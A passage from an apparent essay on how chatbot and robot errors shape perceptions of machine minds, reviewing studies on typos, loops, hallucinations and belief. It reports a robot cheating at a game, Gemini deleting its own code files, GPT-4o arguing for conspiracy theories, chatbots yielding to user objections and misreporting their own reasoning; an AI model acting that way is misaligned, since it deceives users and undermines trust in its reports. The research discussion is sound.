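This result lends little support to the view that errors add perceived mind. The gap in anthropomorphism was almost as large as the gap in liking, so an experiment with more people might well have found that the errors made the robot seem less humanlike. The result for liking was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three ratings. The anthropomorphism scale ran from "fake" to "natural", and rating a robot that way is quite different from judging whether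 it can plan or feel. Every participant in the faulty group encountered all eight errors, so the effects of the loops and the interruptions can't be separated.

Mirnig and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Salem and colleagues, in which a robot's gestures sometimes didn't match its speech. People found the robot more humanlike with mismatched gestures than with matching ones, but they did worse on the task it was helping them with. Perhaps small social oddities make a robot seem more minded, while breakdowns make it seem less so. If so, averaging over both kinds of error would hide the effect.

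A robot that cheats gives clearer evidence, because it can reach the same dishonest result in different ways. In 2010, Short, Hart and colleagues at Yale had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors. Hart explains in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that each game lasted 20 rounds, and that with some participants the robot cheated in three rounds. In one version it announced a different gesture from the one it had made, and in another it changed the gesture itself.

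Participants who played against a cheating robot engaged with it more and talked to it more. According to Mirnig and colleagues, they took the robot's false announcement for a malfunction but its changed gesture for deliberate cheating. This is probably because changing a gesture fits a familiar intention, wanting to win, while a false announcement could just as easily come from a fault in the robot's speech or vision. Unpredictability doesn't explain the difference, since an honest player would expect neither behavior.

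This suggests a limit to what Epley's car example shows. An unexpected event makes people look for an explanation, but they settle on a mental one only if they can think of a goal that fits what happened. This is consistent with the theory, since a desire that doesn't fit the behavior wouldn't help anyone predict it.

### Typing errors and their correction

People know that everyone makes typos, so a typo might make a chat partner seem human, but it might also make the partner seem careless or stupid. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) expected the effect to depend on whether the partner corrected the typo. Someone who corrects a typo has noticed it and apparently cares how it looks, and people tend to think that machines can't notice or care.

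In one experiment, 385 people chatted live with "Angela", a simple chatbot that asked them personal questions. For about half of them, it typed "helo" instead of "help" and corrected it, then did the same with a second word. Participants weren't told whether Angela was a person or a program. They rated how human it seemed, how likely it was to be a human rather than a bot, whether it would get a joke, and whether it ever got tired at work. Their ratings averaged 3.99 on a seven-point scale with the corrected typos and 3.27 without any.

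A second live experiment, with 518 people, added a version of Angela that did not correct its typos. Participants rated it 3.50, almost the same as a version that made no typos (3.45) and clearly below one that corrected them (4.07), so the typos alone had little or no effect. A later question asked which typo the agent had made, and 66 of 173 people in the uncorrected group failed it, compared with 23 of 156 in the corrected group. The results were the same when Bluvstein and colleagues excluded everyone who failed, which suggests that the correction did more than draw attention to the typo.

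These two experiments don't quite show that errors make a machine seem more minded. If participants don't know who is typing, they may simply take a corrected typo as evidence of a person. In a third experiment, 386 participants watched a short greeting in which Angela either made and corrected one typo or made none. Some were told what Angela was, to separate the two possibilities.

| Description of Angela | No typo | Corrected typo | Difference |
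| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 |
| Left unclear | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 |
| Human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 |

When people knew Angela was a chatbot, the gain was less than half as large as when Angela's identity was unclear, and the rating stayed below the middle of the scale. It was still a real gain, though, in a group where no one mistook Angela for a person. The result also fits the untested prediction in *Perceived AGI* that people see evidence of a mind when a chatbot admits a mistake.

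The humanizing effect of corrected typos may not extend to other kinds of error. Bluvstein and colleagues used typos that could come from a finger hitting the wrong key, and they suggest that these may seem especially human because they imply a body. Typos are also harmless. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose and then corrects itself, it has shown that it can notice a mistake, but the patient may pay more attention to the wrong dose than to the correction.

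### Loops that look like distress

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's chatbot Gemini began posting examples of it berating itself after failing at programming tasks. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) describes one from June in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had made. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) reports another in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

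The headline of TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* added that AI chatbots "have never felt more human". By the argument from predictability, Gemini's loops should have looked mindless, since anyone could guess the next line after the first dozen repeats. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* (2025) reports that some users recommended positive reinforcement, though they may have meant it as a practical trick, since they also said that it improves a model's performance.

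Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the Gemini problem "an annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*). Kilpatrick's reaction is what we would expect from the LessWrong post, since people who build a system already have a mechanical explanation for its failures.

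People seem to respond differently to a loop without emotional language. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber whose agent had got stuck asked why it was happening and whether it would use up their quota. Another user called the model unstable. Nobody suggested encouraging it. But the setting may explain much of the difference, since people go to a support forum to get things fixed and share screenshots on social media because they are funny or strange.

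If the contrast is real, the theory's other main factor, elicited agent knowledge, explains it better than unpredictability does. The content of a loop may matter as much as the repetition. Many people have heard someone in despair say the same thing over and over, so repeated text about failure and shame can look like a symptom of distress, while a repeated line about a folder resembles nothing that people normally do.

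Perceived agency and perceived experience may also move in opposite directions. An observer could see less agency in Gemini because it seemed to have lost all control of what it was writing, but more experience because they wondered whether it was suffering. So far the evidence consists of headlines and posts, and nobody has asked a representative group of people to rate such a loop.

Models differ greatly in how often they fail in this way. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports tests in which researchers put several models under pressure over many turns and scored their replies for negative emotion. More than 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a family of Google models, reached the threshold for high negative emotion. The figure was below 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. That version of Gemma's mean frustration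 score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Two systems that fail equally often could therefore leave their users with very different impressions if only one of them fails in emotional language.

### The uncanny valley of agency

Many robots that look almost human make people uneasy, an effect that the roboticist Masahiro Mori named the uncanny valley in 1970. Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder (2025), in *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency*, propose a similar valley for behavior. In their account, users' trust and comfort rise as a system seems more capable of acting by itself, then drop sharply if a system that seems highly agentic turns out to be unreliable in ways users can't make sense of.

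One proposal is that a system whose errors resist correction comes to seem like a "quasi-creature", too independent to be a broken tool and too incoherent to be a partner. The user first treats it as a tool and tries to fix its failures by rewording a request or supplying the context again. When that doesn't work, the user begins to ask what the system has understood or is trying to do, as if it were a person. This fails too, because no consistent set of beliefs and intentions fits its behavior. If so, errors can lead people to look for a mind without making them any happier with the machine.

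Manhaes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a workshop for 37 students and faculty at an art and design university. Working alone, in pairs or in larger groups, participants developed ideas for new services with a chatbot the researchers had set up to behave unpredictably. It lost track of conversations and often fell back on a stock message congratulating the user on a question it might need to investigate. Average frustration was 15.08 on a scale from 1 to 20. Participants who found the chatbot less efficient tended to be more frustrated (r = −0.85).

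The authors present this as an illustration of their theory, not a test, and acknowledge that the groups were small and uneven (5 people worked alone, 12 in pairs and 20 in larger groups). But they call the correlation the "statistical signature" of the valley's slope, which is too strong because they measured perceived efficiency instead of perceived agency. An inefficient printer would also frustrate people, even if they didn't see it as a quasi-creature.

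The correlation also does not show a valley, which would require comfort to rise, fall and rise again as perceived agency increases. If efficiency were a proxy for agency, its correlation of −0.85 with frustration would mean that comfort mostly rose with agency, which is at best one side of a valley. To find the drop, researchers would need to vary how agentic a system seems separately from its reliability, then measure perceived agency and comfort with different questions.

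The workshop comments are more useful. Participants complained that the chatbot was "not remembering the previous conversation" and asked why it didn't understand their instructions. These comments show that forgetfulness and generic answers, which ought to make a machine seem mindless, can prompt people to talk about what is going on in its mind, although people also use words like "remember" and "understand" about software without meaning much by them.

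### When an error adds to perceived mind

A reasonable hypothesis is that an error makes a machine seem more minded when observers can easily explain it by something the machine wants, notices or feels, and less minded when they can think of only a mechanical explanation. The evidence is strongest for noticing, because Bluvstein and colleagues varied whether a chatbot corrected its typos and found an effect even when people knew it was a chatbot. The evidence for wanting comes mainly from the robot that changed its hand at rock-paper-scissors, and the only evidence for feeling is the reactions to Gemini. The observer's knowledge should also matter, since a programmer who recognizes a bug needs a mental explanation less than a user who has never seen it before.

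Researchers could test the hypothesis on the agent that keeps checking the same folder. One group would see only the loop. A second would see the agent say, after the third attempt, that it has been repeating itself and will look elsewhere. A third would see it keep checking the folder while calling itself useless. If the hypothesis is right, participants should rate the second agent higher than the first on agency, and the third higher than the first on experience but not on agency. A fourth group could see the agent make the same statement as the second forty times, checking the same folder again after each one. By the tenth time, this agent should seem as mindless as the first agent.

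## The view that fluent language outweighs errors

People who think fluent language outweighs errors worry less about loops than about fluent falsehoods like the Treaty of Varnholt. They think users treat good language as a sign of good thinking, and so keep crediting a fluent system with knowledge and understanding even when it makes mistakes.

An error that nobody notices can't lower anyone's opinion of a machine, whether its prose is fluent or clumsy. The view that fluency outweighs errors is therefore interesting only if it means that fluent language stops people from noticing errors they would otherwise catch, or makes up for errors they do notice.

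### Good language and good thinking

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) traces the habit of inferring a mind from language to ordinary conversation. What people say usually depends on what they know, how they reason and what they want, so listeners use sentences as evidence about the speaker's mind. This worked well when only people could hold a conversation.

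Mahowald and colleagues describe two fallacies that come from conflating language and thought. One is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thinking, so a system that can write long, coherent text must also know a lot and reason well. The other is to assume that anything bad at thinking must be bad at language. Critics do this when they conclude from a language model's lapses in common sense that it is a poor model of human language.

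When a chatbot writes well but reasons badly, people who infer good thought from good language overrate its reasoning, and people who infer bad language from bad thought underrate its command of English. Both fallacies rest on the same assumption, because "if good at language, then good at thought" is logically equivalent to "if bad at thought, then bad at language." Someone who holds this assumption and sees a fluent chatbot miscount mugs has to explain away either the fluency or the miscount.

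Observers may also infer from clumsy or repetitive language that no thinking lies behind it. Evidence from neuroscience counts against this inference too. People with global aphasia, which is usually caused by a stroke, lose nearly all their language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In brain imaging studies, the areas that respond when people read, hear or produce sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic, listen to music or try to understand computer code.

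Mahowald and colleagues therefore separate formal linguistic competence (knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language to do things in the world). Text from GPT-2, an early model, shows how much the two can differ. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it continued with "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are." Its next sentence began, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The grammar is faultless, but the model had not mentioned any characteristics.

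In the 2024 version of their paper, the researchers judged that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but had patchy functional competence. Much of the second judgment is now out of date, since models have contributed to new mathematics. Inferring good reasoning from fluent language is still a fallacy, however. A current chatbot may reason very well, but its smooth prose is poor evidence of that, because much weaker models also wrote smoothly.

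Fluent language may also make people trust an answer more without changing how much of a mind they perceive in the chatbot. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, draws on psychological research according to which people take the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it is true. A reader could then accept the herring treaty because the sentence about it was easy to read, without forming any opinion of the chatbot that wrote it. There is little direct evidence that fluency raises perceived mind. Kang and colleagues found no consistent link between fluency and perceived consciousness, but all their passages came from one fluent model and so probably differed little in fluency.

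### Missed, forgiven or unchecked

A reader who has just read about the Treaty of Varnholt might still rate the chatbot highly for any of three reasons. She may have missed the error because she knows no Baltic history and had no way to look it up. She may have noticed it and forgiven it, perhaps because the rest of the answer was useful. Or she may have relied on the confident tone and skipped a quick search that would have exposed the error.

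Average ratings can't tell these apart. Suppose that a share *p* of readers notices an error and that each of them lowers her rating by *c* points. The average rating then falls by

p × c

The average rating could fall by half a point because a quarter of the readers noticed the errors and took off two points each, or because everyone noticed and took off half a point. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether most readers missed the errors or noticed them and were lenient.

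Telling people the correct answer partway through an experiment can help show whether they had noticed an error. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rate their trust in a chatbot's responses, learn the correct response, and then rate their trust again. If trust drops after people learn that an answer was wrong, they probably had not noticed the error. If it does not drop, they either forgave the error or never thought it important. To distinguish errors people missed from answers they never checked, an experiment also needs something like an easy way to check answers or a reward for being right.

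### Can good language make up for false answers?

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared the effects of fluency and accuracy in *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026). (A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact.) They wrote four versions of a conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*, combining fluent or curt language with correct or false answers, and screened their readers with a quiz. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers.

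It is easy to read too much into this tie. Suppose that fluent language adds *f* points to a rating, that false answers take away *e* points, and that the two effects simply add up. If *b* is the rating of the curt, correct chatbot, the fluent, wrong one gets

b + f − e

The two chatbots tie when *f* equals *e*, so the result suggests that good language offset the errors, not that it outweighed them. Readers may have minded the errors a good deal and liked the fluent style just as much. Both effects may also have been small, since the chatbots would tie if *f* and *e* were each a tenth of a point.

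A tie also doesn't show whether readers missed the errors or forgave them, since even someone who does well on a quiz can overlook a particular false statement. Curt language can be well formed, as in "Yes, in 1743," so readers may have marked the curt chatbot down for seeming unhelpful or rude rather than for bad language.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. When the model lacked its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief as much as arguing against it lowered belief. People also rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy more positively than the one that argued against it, and it increased their trust in AI more.

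Accuracy evidently did not make the debunking AI more persuasive. We would expect this if people judge an argument mainly by how well the speaker makes it. But the researchers chose theories that participants were unsure about, so many participants probably couldn't have recognized a false claim from memory. Both arguers in the experiments were also articulate, so measuring how much of the persuasion came from good language would require comparing them with a clumsy one.

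### False health advice and a button to check it

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied a chatbot's conversational style and gave some participants a way to check the answers. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 participants they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received an answer containing false information, in a style that was either highly conversational or less so. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

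Participants found the false information more credible when the style was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply this belief, so they were more trusting.

This belief is close to a low opinion of a machine's mind, so the experiment comes closer than the others here to connecting language, perceived mind and trust. The connection is still indirect, because Liao and Sundar varied the style of the answers but did not separately vary what people believed about machines. Sundar also points out that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. That alone might increase trust, and it might also make the system seem less mechanical.

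The researchers also divided participants into four groups. One saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a verification button before continuing, one could choose whether to click it, and one had no such tool. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked. Trust fell only among those who clicked, not among those who only saw the warning icon.

Forgiveness doesn't easily explain that pattern. If people had already spotted the false claim and decided to overlook it, they would have learned nothing new from a tool that confirmed it was unsupported. The fall in trust suggests that many hadn't recognized the error until they checked. Part of the fall may also reflect who chose to check, since people who click a verification button are probably more doubtful to begin with.

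People who didn't click the optional button passed up an easy way to check a health claim. The confident tone may have taken the place of checking, but they may also have just wanted to finish the survey. If tone was responsible, people who got the highly conversational answers should have clicked less often than those who got the plainer ones, but a single figure for everyone can't show whether they did.

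### Wrong advice and the loss of "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer when they are uncertain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about, because language models learn largely from online text and tend to make up details missing from it.

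Step 3.5 Flash, the model that gave the advice, was wrong almost every time. For example, Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked what vehicle she drives, the model answered a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflects her practical and resourceful nature.

In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. After that, the researchers used prerecorded answers from the model so that technical faults could not affect the results. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it.

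| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. They were also more confident. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

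The payments allow a rough check on how sensible this was. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to gain

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

by answering, so answering pays only if she is more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI advice gave correct answers to 16 percent of questions and wrong answers to about 76 percent, which works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question. Those without AI lost about half a cent. Anyone who had replied "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

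Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, relying on it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This seems too quick, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone used to chatbots that are mostly right has some reason to expect good advice about films too. The researchers tried the same questions on three stronger models, which all failed on the question about Monica's car but were often correct on the others. They acknowledge that the effect might be different when the advice is usually correct. The participants misjudged how reliable the model was on this task, but they had little evidence to judge it by.

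In the fourth experiment, the payments reduced the average number of times people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent. The advice was equally bad with and without payment, so some participants must have been able to do better than the model when they had a reason to. This supports the explanation that ready-made answers take the place of thinking and checking. If people had no means of catching the errors, paying them should not have reduced the damage. But the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so we can't tell whether paid participants checked more or trusted their own memories more.

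It is also unclear whether fluency contributed at all. No participants received the same wrong answers in curt or broken English, and the two words "Fiat 500" might have been as effective as the sentence about Monica's resourceful nature. The researchers offer fluency as one possible mechanism, but also suggest that people may trust AI in general, or that having an answer at hand makes committing to one seem less risky. Giving half the participants bare answers would help separate these explanations, as would having the same advice come from a stranger.

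### People who notice and keep using the system

The evidence that people forgive errors comes mostly from their own accounts. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found that hallucinations didn't make users mistrust a model in every situation. Their trust came to depend on the situation, including how risky a mistake would be and how much was at stake in the decision. It also depended on their knowledge of the subject and their earlier experience, and some relied on intuition to sense that an answer was false.

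People who still rate a fluent chatbot highly after catching an error may have learned where it is weak rather than forgiven the error. A man who catches a chatbot inventing a treaty may stop asking it about history but still let it reword his emails. If he then gives it four out of five overall, he appears to have ignored the error. A questionnaire that asks only about trust in the chatbot as a whole would miss the change in how he uses it. Still, people may describe themselves as more careful than they actually are when they are in a hurry and an answer is on the screen.

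### When the error is easy to see

A skeptic can object that nearly all of these tasks were hard to check. The film questions were deliberately obscure, and participants already felt unsure about the conspiracy theories. People who don't know an answer often accept one from someone who seems to know it, and a tourist will follow a stranger's wrong directions even if the stranger mumbles. On this account, the experiments show how people behave when they don't know the answer, and fluent language is incidental.

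The false health claims offer a partial reply, because a conversational style made them more credible even though Liao describes some of them as "ridiculous". But the experiment compared two styles of presenting false information. If average credibility had been 2.0 out of 7 in the plainer style and 2.5 in the conversational one, the style would have helped, but most people would still have rejected the claim. Since every participant received false information, the comparison also can't show how much the falsehoods reduced the assistant's credibility. And a claim that a health researcher finds ridiculous may seem only surprising to someone else.

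Other evidence suggests that errors matter when people see them. In the experiment that measured reliance by bids, people who saw more errors used the AI tool less. Prestes's raters were good at spotting contradictions when told to ignore fluency. Neither experiment compared fluent with clumsy language, so they can't show that fluent language does nothing to offset a visible error. But they are evidence against the strongest version of the view, that people forgive a system almost anything as long as it speaks well.

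How well fluent language hides an error probably depends on where a reader has to look to find it. A reader can discover that a treaty is invented only by checking something outside the text, and a well-written sentence gives her no reason to check. Good grammar does not hide text that repeats itself in a loop. A shopping list described as having "four items" but containing only three falls in between. A reader can find the mistake without a reference book, but she has to count the items, and a tidy-looking list may not make her want to.

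## Whether these failures show that a mind is missing

The most famous argument that getting stuck in a loop shows the lack of a mind concerns a digger wasp. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

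Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote's history. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told it in a 1963 book about the brain, comparing the wasp's behavior to a set of computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, popularized it in *Scientific American* and coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story over thirty years to express a fear about free will, that humans may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

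The experiments had mixed results from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty trials in 1879, also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers, and she stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In a much more systematic test, published by Jane Brockmann in 1985, 12 of 31 wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke out of the loop, 5 stopped looking for their prey and 4 didn't finish for other reasons.

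Repeating the visit may also make sense for the wasp. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn around, so a wasp that skipped it would need another way to pull in her prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey helped keep it from getting stuck in the nest. Wasps that loop on this test can also be clever about other things. One species that repeated the visit up to twenty times also looks after several nests at once, checks how much food is left in each, and adjusts what it brings, even a day later.

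Keijzer suspects that people like the story partly because the experimenter has complete control over the wasp, and things under someone's control stop looking like agents. That would explain why the story feels convincing without giving us a reason to believe it.

To learn anything about the wasp's mind from her loop, we need to know why she repeats the visit. A failure is evidence that a capacity is missing only if the failure is more likely without the capacity than with it. In terms of odds,

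odds after = odds before × P(failure if the capacity is missing) / P(failure if it is present)

Suppose an agent without goals would get stuck in 20 percent of long searches and an agent with goals in 10 percent. Seeing one loop then doubles the odds that the agent has no goals. If both kinds of agent got stuck equally often, the loop would tell us nothing. What we can infer therefore depends on what causes the failure and on which capacity is in question. (Agency and experience here mean what a system can actually do or feel, whatever people perceive in it.)

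### How language models get stuck

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the whole text back into the model.

Language models are very good at continuing a pattern, which is why a few examples in a prompt can be enough to show them a new task. The same ability makes repetition self-reinforcing. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the probability of repeated words rose almost steadily with the number of earlier repeats. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten repeats of a sentence made it significantly more probable in every model tested, and that even a single repeated token can start the process.

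Long loops are far more common when each repeat makes the next one more likely. If an agent always has a 50 percent chance of repeating its line about the folder, it will repeat the line ten times in a row about 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance instead climbs from 50 percent to 70, 85 and 95, then stays at 99, ten repeats in a row will happen about 27 percent of the time.

The same thing happens in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at once. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it. In one of the two models, the word that dominated a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

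Whether a model loops also depends on a setting outside the model: how the program running it picks tokens. In the experiments in *Penalty Decoding* (2023), repetition reinforced itself strongly when the program always took the most probable token, and much less when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models may also repeat themselves when they are unsure what comes next. Smaller models do this more often, while larger ones with more training tend to make something up. The same gap in knowledge might therefore lead one model to loop and another to produce a fluent falsehood like the Treaty of Varnholt. A user would probably find the first model mindless and the second well informed.

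### How they come to sound generic

A model trained to predict text learns to assign high probability to the phrases people commonly use at funerals. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgments of its replies. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, note that this training reduces harmful output but can make a model less creative.

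Even a slight preference among raters could greatly affect what a model writes. Suppose raters compare a stock opening for the funeral speech with an odd one about the grandmother's cheating at cards, and prefer the stock one in 55 of 100 comparisons. If training rewards the model for every comparison it wins, the model gets the most reward by using the stock opening every time, even though the raters were almost evenly divided. In practice the effect should be milder, because developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point.

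Raters in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study found the models' formulaic replies more empathic than the human ones, which is some evidence that raters like such text. A banal reply may therefore reflect what raters preferred more than what the model can write. GPT-4.5 could write differently, since judges took it for the human about twice as often when it was told to play a character.

### How they come to contradict themselves

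Picking tokens at random reduces loops but makes contradictions possible. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time when someone asks whether the 14:10 runs on Sundays, and "no" the rest of the time. The probability that two separate answers conflict is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

This assumes that the model has no access to its first answer when it gives the second. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, note that language models are stateless, meaning they keep no record of an exchange unless a program puts it back into the input. They add that small changes in wording can add up to very different answers.

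Users can cause reversals too. If a traveler objects that the train surely doesn't run on Sundays, the objection becomes part of the text the model continues, and in human conversation a polite speaker often gives way to such an objection. Training on ratings may strengthen the tendency to give way if raters prefer responses that agree with them.

How often this happens depends on the model. In Prestes's 2026 test, the worst of the small models contradicted itself in nearly a third of answer pairs at the middle temperature setting. The leading models that Kelly and colleagues tested were also inconsistent, sometimes getting a question right on one attempt and wrong on a repeat or close variant.

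### Whether an inconsistent system can have beliefs

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot doesn't have beliefs of its own. When a chatbot is supposed to think of an object for the user to identify through yes-or-no questions, it doesn't settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer rules out more objects. If the user gives up, the chatbot may name a teapot, but if the user then regenerates that reply, it may name a watering can, which fits all the same answers. A player who had been thinking of a teapot from the start would name the teapot again.

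In their view, a chatbot's character works the same way. It is never fixed as one particular speaker, and a range of characters that fit the conversation so far remains possible. They conclude that it makes little sense to speak literally of the chatbot's beliefs or intentions, though it can play a character who has them.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for teaching students about language models. It also compares the chatbot's play to a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which no one picks an object in advance and one emerges from the answers. This comparison weakens the argument, because Wheeler's players were people, who could play without a fixed object and still have beliefs about many other things. But they knew they hadn't agreed on an object, whereas a chatbot may say it has thought of one. The game is therefore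 better evidence that chatbots misreport their own thinking than that they have no beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem is easy to fix, for example by having the chatbot record an object in notes hidden from the user. If a line of hidden text is enough to pass the test, then passing or failing it can hardly settle whether a system has a mind.

Perrier and Bennett make a broader case about language model agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Before we can say that something plans or reasons, they argue, we have to be able to pick it out and recognize it again. They set four conditions:

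- identifiability (we can tell the agent apart from its surroundings)
- continuity (it remains the same agent during a single run)
- persistence (it remains the same agent from one run to the next)
- consistency (its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another)

They argue that these agents have "pathologies of agency" that undermine all four. The underlying model is stateless, picks words partly at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording, and receives everything as text. If the same request produces two incompatible plans, we have little reason to say that a single agent made both.

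This is a good reason not to assume that such a system will behave tomorrow as it did today. It is a weaker reason to deny agency altogether, because Perrier and Bennett themselves treat agency as a matter of degree and want researchers to measure how stable these systems are. An agent with a saved memory and a task list presumably meets the conditions better than a model without them, although Perrier and Bennett maintain that the underlying problems remain.

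Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, would deny that language models use language as humans do, even if the models never contradicted themselves. On their view, language is something living bodies do together. A living body is always at risk of breaking down and has to act to keep going, so things matter to it. People use language to manage the tensions that arise when they act together. Language models have no bodies, don't take part in shared activities in this sense, and have nothing at stake.

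If Birhane and McGann are right, chatbots aren't really speaking, but their contradictions don't prove it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a chatbot that stayed consistent through a long conversation would not justify its users' belief that it has a mind. Its consistency might only make the illusion stronger.

### Stable dispositions

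Inconsistency matters more on theories that define belief and desire by what a system tends to do. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for example, defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories, some of this kind, to agents built on language models, and concludes that such agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories.

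Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think there is good evidence that language models represent the world. In one study, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program could then read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a representation counts as a belief only if it guides behavior in a fairly stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

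One suggested reply to the argument that inconsistent chatbots lack minds is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. An agent playing chess on Tuesday needn't share the goals of one that was writing a poem on Monday. This explains differences between conversations, but not why a chatbot contradicts itself about the Sunday train within the same conversation.

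The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied answers, and that contradictions are evidence of lying. This could explain why a chatbot gives way when a user objects. But it doesn't explain why the same model gives different answers to an identical question from the same user, since the user's wishes haven't changed. Random sampling explains those contradictions better. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how far behavior changes with the prompt.

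Dispositions allow exceptions. A man who believes that a shop closes at six may still turn up at half past six because he wasn't thinking. On this kind of theory, if 99 of a model's 100 answers are that the 14:10 train runs on Sundays, it is reasonable to say that the model believes this. If only 50 are, it has no belief about that train, though it may have beliefs about others.

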